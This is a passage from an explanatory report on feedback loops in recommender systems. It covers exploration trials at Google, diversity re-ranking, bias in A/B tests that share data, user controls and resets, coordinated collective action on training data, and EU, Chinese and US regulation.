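Exploration can supply evidence that weighting can't. The bedtime clips may have supplied it by accident, but some platforms explore on purpose. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe trials at Google on one of the largest short-video platforms. In one trial, they reserved some places in the feed for new videos and for older ones with few positive responses. The comparison group got the normal ranking, with no deliberate exploration.

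A video lost its reserved places after a set number of positive responses. The team counted only the positive responses it received after that, so that the extra exposure wouldn't inflate the result. With exploration, 58.5% more videos went on to get more than 1,000 positive responses within a week. Over three months, about 50% more passed thresholds from 10,000 to 10 million, so exploration found future hits as well as niche videos. The gap between the groups also widened over time, which the team attributes to creators in the exploration group producing more videos that found an audience.

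Su and colleagues tested whether a larger pool of successful videos benefits viewers by hiding a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of people who had a satisfying visit each day fell, and the drop grew over time and as more videos were hidden. The team infers that adding videos through exploration would raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but random removal also hides established favourites, whereas exploration adds videos that the system had passed over, which could be worth much less to viewers. The team also accepts that the benefit may level off as the pool grows.

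Another of their trials gives more direct evidence that exploration improves the next model, a step of the loop that few live trials isolate. They kept separate logs for users with and without exploration and trained one model on each. Both models then served recommendations in the same way, without exploring, so any difference came from the training data. The model trained on the exploration log satisfied users more, and its advantage kept growing over three months.

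Reserved places are a blunt way to explore, because they ignore how much the system already knows about a video. Su and colleagues also tested a form of Thompson sampling, in which the ranking score is a random draw around the model's prediction. The variance of the draw is

$$\sigma^2\,\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi, \qquad \Sigma=\epsilon I+\sum_{\tau}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top,$$

where $\phi$ is the neural network's numerical description of a user-video pair, the sum runs over all pairs in the log, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The variance is large when the log contains few similar pairs, so unfamiliar videos sometimes get a high draw and reach the top. In a six-week trial, positive responses to recent videos rose by between 1.2% and 2.6%, depending on how recent they were. The number of satisfied daily users rose too, so this version had no visible short-term cost.

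Later work at Google tried to waste fewer of these exploratory views. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that withholds a new video from anyone whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. Assuming every satisfaction rate was equally plausible at the start, the cutoff is roughly 30% for a video that has satisfied 40 of its first 100 viewers. It is roughly 14% for one that has satisfied four of its first ten, because the average is still uncertain. The filter reduced exploratory views by 20%, yet the pool of videos the system could recommend grew by 10%.

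The filter can bring back part of the original problem because it relies on the model's own predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a person will dislike a video, the filter withholds the video, and with it the viewing data that could correct the prediction. It is also unclear how much unfamiliar content people want. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) studies the point at which users stop benefiting from more exploration. It criticises earlier methods for assuming that more exploration is desirable until performance drops sharply.

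### Repetition, variety and demotion

Other remedies limit how much a recommender can concentrate on one interest. The simplest is a limit on repetition, but it does little if the next video is nearly identical to the last. In Jiang and colleagues' model, interest in a whole category can grow unchecked even if no video appears twice, so the growing catalogue they favour would need to keep adding new kinds of content. A limit on repetition also creates the zero propensities that CAFL has to work around.

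Re-ranking for diversity deals with near-duplicates. A standard method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), fills a list one place at a time with the item that has the highest value of

$$\lambda\times\text{predicted relevance}-(1-\lambda)\times\text{similarity to the closest item already listed}.$$

Suppose a football video already tops the list and $\lambda=0.7$. A second football video has a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 to the first, so it scores 0.29. A cooking video with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.39 and takes the next place. The viewer gives up 0.2 of relevance, but the system gets a response to a cooking video that a ranking by relevance alone would have left out.

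MMR still relies on predicted relevance, so a video the model scores far too low may never appear. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) compared MMR with a system designed to recommend items outside a person's familiar interests. MMR made lists more varied, but its recommendations were less unexpected than the other system's. The comparison was offline, so it doesn't show which lists people would prefer. The tail-boost re-ranking of city venues instead promoted those with few recent visitors.

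Some evidence from a live platform supports recommending a wider variety of content. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a YouTube trial that diversified home page recommendations. More people watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over the course of the trial, which lasted more than four months.

Engineers can also make the model respond less strongly to new behaviour. Regularisation did this in the watch-time model, and Kalimeris and colleagues simulated a related remedy that makes each update to a user's profile smaller than the last. This slowed the narrowing of recommendations. But the remedy only delays the amplification in their model, because their theorem that preferences keep growing holds for updates of any size. It would also make a recommender slower to adapt when someone develops a new interest.

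In their trial on Facebook, Kalimeris and colleagues instead reduced exposure to videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed but some users might find objectionable, especially in large amounts. The team used a classifier to estimate the probability that a video contained such content, and selected people for whom these videos had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. For half of these people, the team multiplied the videos' ranking scores by 0.1. The trial lasted three weeks, with 37,000 people in each group.

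The treatment group saw progressively fewer borderline videos than the control group, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The ranking had been showing these people many borderline videos because it predicted that they would respond to them, but weakening the loop did not reduce engagement, at least in this group.

The 2% is a maximum, and the team gives no margin of error for it. The trial does not show that anyone's taste for such videos declined, since people may have responded to better alternatives. A loop could explain the growing gap in exposure, with fewer views leading to fewer positive responses and then to lower scores, but the team did not separate this from the direct effect of the demotion.

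### How a shared model misleads a test

Platforms usually decide whether to adopt such changes by running A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version and the rest the old one. As in the bedtime trial, both groups' responses often go into the same training data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

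Testing two algorithms against each other while they share data is especially unfair to exploration. Suppose 10% of viewers click on video A and 12% on video B. A "greedy" algorithm always shows the video with the higher click rate so far. After an unlucky start it has settled on A, so on its own it gets 100 clicks per 1,000 viewers. A second algorithm shows a random video to one viewer in ten and the current leader to everyone else. Once its data show that B is better, it gets 119 clicks per 1,000 viewers. If the two share their data, the greedy algorithm also switches to B for every viewer and gets 120 clicks. The test now favours the greedy algorithm, which would have done much worse alone.

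*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal occurs for several standard algorithms. On its own, the greedy algorithm loses clicks at a steady rate on average, compared with always showing the best item. When it also learns from the data of a competitor that explores, its total loss stays below a fixed limit. However, if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data doesn't change which one wins.

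One proposed warning sign is a fall in overall performance as a company gives more traffic to the apparent winner. If this happens, the winner was probably relying on the other algorithm's exploration.

Brennan and colleagues analysed a test in which a platform boosted recently published content in a quarter of countries. In the other countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the treated countries. This suggests that responses in the treated countries changed recommendations elsewhere through shared data, although the evidence is a correlation across countries and the team does not consider it fully rigorous.

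Pooling can also hide why people clicked. If one algorithm has weather data and recommends umbrellas only when it rains, a second algorithm without weather data will learn from the shared log that people often click on umbrellas and start recommending them in sunshine. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates this kind of error and finds that it persists for as long as the test runs. Keeping separate logs removes the error but leaves each model with less data.

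A small test may also fail to change the wider system. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) reports that a new thumbnail format at Roblox, an online gaming platform, made no significant difference in tests but appeared to improve results after each launch. Creators may have adapted their thumbnails, and content that suited the format may have gained exposure and then more engagement. Changes to the ranking followed a similar pattern. Comparisons before and after a launch can pick up other changes too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

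### Tests that separate the loops

The table gives four designs that reduce the problem.

| Design | How it separates the versions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Data-diverted | Each model trains only on its own users' responses | Less training data, which may harm one model more than the other |
| User-corpus co-diverted | Users and items are both divided, and each group sees only its own items | Less training data and fewer items to recommend |
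| Cluster-randomised | Whole countries, or groups with similar interests, get the same version | Less precise results, and some leakage between clusters |
| Switchback | Everyone gets one version for a time, then the other | Earlier recommendations affect later behaviour, and demand changes over time |

In Brennan and colleagues' main simulation, dividing both users and items removed the most bias. Clustering removed the least, but it left neither model short of data. In data-diverted tests, a company can use two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the comparison, which avoids comparing a small group's model with a large group's.

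Dividing the items among groups can reduce viewing time even when there is nothing to test. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same policy in every group at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They kept 10% of viewers in a group and reduced its share of creators from 70% to 10%. Viewing time for exploratory content fell by 12.3%, and viewing time across the whole feed fell by about a tenth as much.

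A likely reason is that a recommender picks the best match from what is available, and the best of a few candidates is usually worse than the best of many. If a fraction $p$ of items remains and exceptionally good matches are common enough to follow a power law, Shen and colleagues show that the expected loss in the quality of the best match approaches

$$1-p^{1/\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means more exceptional matches. With $\alpha=10$ and $p=0.1$ the loss is 21%, however large the platform. If exceptional matches are rarer, the loss shrinks as the platform grows.

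Su and colleagues' finding about successful videos came from groups with 5% of users and 5% of videos. They kept the shares equal so that the result would carry over to the full platform, but it may not carry over completely. Viewers in both groups had far fewer videos to choose from than usual, so a new video faced weaker competition.

### Tests that end too early

Even a well-separated test can end before the loop has had time to take effect. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who said tests usually last between three days and three months. They also said that on social media, a ranking change can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows smoothly towards its full size, a two-week test captures a little over a quarter of it.

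The experts did not think short tests usually point in the wrong direction. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is reassuring for ordinary product changes but less so for feedback loops. If the two versions shared training data, the longer test would have the same bias as the shorter one, and two months may be too short for creators and users' tastes to adjust.

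The exceptions also include changes that might weaken a harmful loop. When Facebook removed signals of content quality from some users' rankings, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks. A team judging the change at that point would have dropped it, but by three months watch time had risen above that of the comparison group.

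## What control do users and regulators have over the loop?

The remedies described so far depend on platforms choosing to adopt them. Users can also try to change the loop themselves by giving the system instructions or coordinating what they do on the platform, and governments can regulate companies.

### Instructions in the user's own words

On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting people tell its recommender in plain language what they want to see. Hutchinson (2026) describes how this works in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*. Users open a list of interests that the software has inferred from their activity, where they can add or remove topics or type a request to a chatbot. The changes take effect immediately in the main feed and in Reels, Facebook's short-video section. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked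 or disliked about it.

Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes the main controls on other platforms. Instagram has topic controls for its feed, Reels and Explore page, and lets people reset their recommendations. TikTok has keyword filters and a "Manage Topics" setting, though TikTok says the setting does not remove any subject entirely.

### When an instruction and a click disagree

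Trattner, who researches news recommenders, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is waiting for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. The reader can now ask Facebook to stop. Meta combines such requests with the signals it already uses, so it is unclear how much later behaviour would override a request.

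Such conflicts are common enough that Meta mentioned them when it introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, noting that some people liked a post and then asked to see less of the same. According to Popular Science's *You can now tell Facebook to stop feeding you posts you hate*, the buttons changed a post's ranking score only temporarily. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that the 2026 tool also gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period.

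A time limit makes sense for an added interest, because the extra weight works like exploration. The system shows the topic for a while, collects responses and then uses them to set the topic's weight. A limit makes less sense for a rejected interest, because while the system holds a topic back, it collects few responses that could lower its estimate of the person's interest. The old estimate may still be in place when the limit runs out.

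Suppose someone asks for no gambling videos and a week later watches one to the end. The log doesn't show whether they changed their mind or gave in to a habit they were trying to break. If the system responds by recommending more gambling videos, the instruction fails just when someone trying to break the habit needs it, whereas someone who has changed their mind can simply cancel the instruction. This supports Trattner's proposal that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while a milder "show less" can still adapt to behaviour.

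### What a reset leaves in place

After an Instagram reset, the user's later interactions personalise recommendations again. The watch-time model shows why the new recommendations may resemble the old ones. With a stable signal of 2 minutes and a feedback strength of 0.5, the prediction for a video settled at 4 minutes. If a reset returns the prediction to zero, the next three retrainings raise it to 2, 3 and 3.5 minutes, and it approaches 4 again. The reset changes the starting point but not the final value, which depends only on the video's quality and the strength of the feedback.

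A reset can make a lasting difference if the loop has more than one possible outcome. On the two-video page, deleting all the clicks and choosing the starting order at random again could put B on top, where it would stay. But the new order would be as arbitrary as the old one.

Resetting one profile leaves the shared model intact, including everything it has learned from other people. After a few clicks, the model may match the user with the same kind of people as before. If the old feed changed the user's tastes, the first clicks after the reset will reflect those changes.

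### Do the controls change what people see?

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls with automated accounts on its phone app. They found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, which let them vary only what happened next.

Each account trained on a topic watched 25 videos from a search, then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The account's topic made up 44.5% of the recommended videos for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. In accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each.

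The team then compared ways of showing disinterest. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the videos shown to accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no personalisation. In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five. But users have to hold a finger on the video or open the "Share" menu to find it.

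After 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the accounts that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than those still rejecting it. Among accounts that had only skipped videos, relapses occurred in all five runs for cooking, four for fitness and two for betting. They were less common among accounts that had used "Not Interested", with two each for cooking and fitness.

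These accounts gave TikTok contradictory evidence, so a relapse isn't necessarily a fault. Someone who had started to enjoy cooking again would welcome it, but for someone trying to stop gambling, a few weak moments could undo 200 videos of effort. The counts are also rough. The statistical test treats each video as an independent observation, but watching one cooking video can lead to several more, so two accounts with the same history can end up being shown different videos by chance.

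A more radical option is a feed that doesn't use clicks at all. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton project presented at the CHI conference in 2026, built one for the social network Bluesky. The user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include. It then scores posts against those rules. The user can edit each part and choose how much to weight relevance, recency and popularity.

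Fifteen people, nearly all academics, used Bonsai for at least a week and built 36 feeds. Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of these feeds with the users' instructions. They rated 70% of the posts as relevant, 16% as irrelevant and 7% as ones the instructions should have excluded. The study did not include the same test on Bluesky's ordinary feeds, so it doesn't show how much better Bonsai follows people's wishes.

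One participant was glad they could like or reply to a post without worrying about how it would affect future recommendations. When a feed relies on written instructions alone, the loop can continue only if users become interested in something they see and rewrite the instructions. Some participants did not think more work on the instructions was worth the effort once a feed was good enough. Others, including one who tried to describe their own sense of humour, could not put their preferences into words. Several wanted a mixture of written instructions and learning from examples.

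### How a small group can change what a model learns

One person's clicks hardly affect a model that learns from millions of people, but a group that coordinates its behaviour can have a large effect. Such coordination is called algorithmic collective action. It is the counterpart of performative power, because users influence the platform.

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large the group has to be. Its members add an unusual signal to their data and pair it with the outcome they want the model to learn. For example, freelancers could all put a rare character in their CVs and list the same skill. Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the training data and $\xi$ the share of everyone else's data that contains the signal by coincidence. If the model fits its training data as well as possible, it will respond to the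 signal as the group wants in at least this proportion of cases:

$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi .$$

A group that contributes 1% of the data, using a signal that appears by coincidence in one record in a thousand, succeeds at least 90% of the time. In a dataset of 100,000 records, the group contributes 1,000 with the signal, and only 99 of the other 99,000 contain it, so the model learns what the signal means almost entirely from the group. If the signal appears by coincidence in more than about 1% of records, the formula no longer guarantees any success, so a small group has to choose a rare signal.

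*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) applied this idea to music. Using a model that a major streaming service had released for extending playlists, the researchers simulated fans who all add the same song by a little-known artist to their playlists. One strategy is to place the song directly after a track that few other playlists contain, so that the model learns to recommend the song whenever that track appears. With less than 0.01% of the training data, the fans could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about as often in the data. Placing the song at random worked much less well.

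The experiment covered one retraining and did not simulate how listeners would respond to the extra recommendations. The loop could keep promoting the song after the fans stopped if listeners enjoyed it, but the next model might drop it if they skipped it. The method would also work for a record label with enough fake accounts, and a platform that defends against such accounts may block real fans too.

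Groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that a group's success could fall by up to 75% when a second group pursued its own goal at the same time.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the broadest set of rules. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can change them. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* is one such disclosure. For instance, Instagram uses the time someone has spent on an author's content over the past 84 days to predict how long they will watch Reels. Readers can learn from this how behaviour affects the next recommendation, but not the reverse.

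Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. That version stops a person's own history from determining their feed, but it doesn't rule out other loops. The two-video page keeps no profiles and ranks by everyone's clicks, so it would satisfy Article 38 while continuing to favour whichever video came first.

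A user's choice of a feed without profiling also has to last. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had opted out of it. The court ordered Meta to preserve their choice when they closed and reopened either app.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply most directly to the loop. They require the largest platforms to assess whether their services endanger public debate, mental health or the protection of minors, among other things. Platforms must do this every year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks. They must consider how their recommenders contribute and then reduce the risks, for example by testing and adapting their algorithms. These duties can cover effects that build up over many turns of the loop. However, the companies choose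 most of the methods, and the Act does not require a comparison with a model that has stopped learning. Outside auditors check compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The fine concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to public data rather than ranking. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X to the recommender, including X's switch to a system based on its Grok model. In February, it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations could lead to compulsive use. The TikTok case is much more relevant to the loop than the fine because it concerns how repeated recommendations affect people.

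Article 40 gives approved researchers access to internal data to study these risks. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025, and they say researchers can request, for example, data used to personalise recommendations and A/B test results. This could let outsiders follow the same people and their feeds over many turns of the loop.

For children, the Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with lasting effects. According to Trattner, the guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when judging whether a platform complies with the Act. He wants similar protection for adults and sees the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission was still preparing in November 2026, as an opportunity to introduce it.

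### Rules in China and the United States

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users some control over the profile as well as the feed. Platforms must let people turn off personalised recommendations and choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. Like a reset, deleting a tag may not have a lasting effect if the system can infer the interest again. The rules also forbid models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and require companies to review their algorithms regularly. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the government.

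In November 2024, Chinese regulators began a campaign against "information cocoons", a common Chinese term for filter bubbles. They told platforms to make recommendations more varied and to stop using very similar content to keep people hooked. The campaign targets an effect that builds up over many turns of the loop, but the announcement set no numerical standard for variety. Platforms must also balance variety against the requirement in the 2022 rules that algorithms promote "mainstream values".

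In the United States, the main state laws on feeds protect minors. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prohibits "addictive feeds" for people under 18 unless a parent consents. These are, roughly, feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device. The state's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the Act takes effect 180 days after she issues the final version. California's SB 976 has a similar ban. It first applied only to users a platform knew were minors, but from January 2027 platforms must take steps to establish users' ages. A federal appeals court largely declined to block the California law in September 2025.

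These two laws act directly on the personal loop by preventing a minor's past behaviour from determining what the feed shows next. They still allow posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. In the X experiment, such follows seemed to preserve the algorithm's influence after people left the algorithmic feed. The laws also do little about posts that other people make to succeed in ranked feeds, and minors see those posts too.

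*‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* (Mineo, 2026) reports that Australia has proposed letting users opt out of recommendation algorithms. Like Article 38, the opt-out would help only the people who use it, and their friends' feeds would not change.

### What regulators can't yet test

Turning off personalisation can expose users to more untrustworthy content, as the chronological feeds did in the 2020 Facebook experiment. Cass Sunstein, who once warned about the Daily Me, told Mineo that he likes recommendation algorithms and is glad not to see posts about hockey or Beethoven. He would prefer a legal right not to be manipulated. Enforcing that right would require distinguishing manipulation from good recommendations, which isn't possible from clicks alone.

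Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, argue that governments lack both the tests and the staff to inspect algorithms that keep adapting to people. They give the example of Instagram, which in 2012 restricted searches for content promoting self-harm and eating disorders after pressure from advocacy groups. The people promoting this content adapted to the restrictions and became more popular. The sleep reminders on the Chinese video platform also backfired, and a review beforehand could easily have approved either change.

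A company decides how strongly its system responds to a click and how long a user's instruction stays in effect. Regulators can set requirements for both without predicting what anyone will watch. The company's control over these settings weakens an argument that Matias and Wright attribute to Facebook's Nick Clegg, that Facebook bears less responsibility for its algorithms because they respond to unpredictable people.

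Outside audits can check some of this. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built software that learns which TikTok videos to like in order to steer the feed towards a chosen topic and mood. It can test how far a feed can be steered, but not how often ordinary users end up with such a feed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier audits and found that their conclusions often held only for a short time, because the platform and its content had changed. A single audit is therefore weak evidence of how a loop behaves over several years.

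Trattner suggests testing corrections over time, for instance by checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date. Outsiders could do this with automated accounts like those of Kaplan and colleagues. Measuring how retraining affects real people is harder because it requires a group whose model has stopped learning, which only the platform can create. Article 40 gives researchers access to data that a platform already has, so it doesn't help if the platform never ran such a trial. The Commission could press for a trial under Article 35, which lists testing recommenders among the ways to reduce risk.
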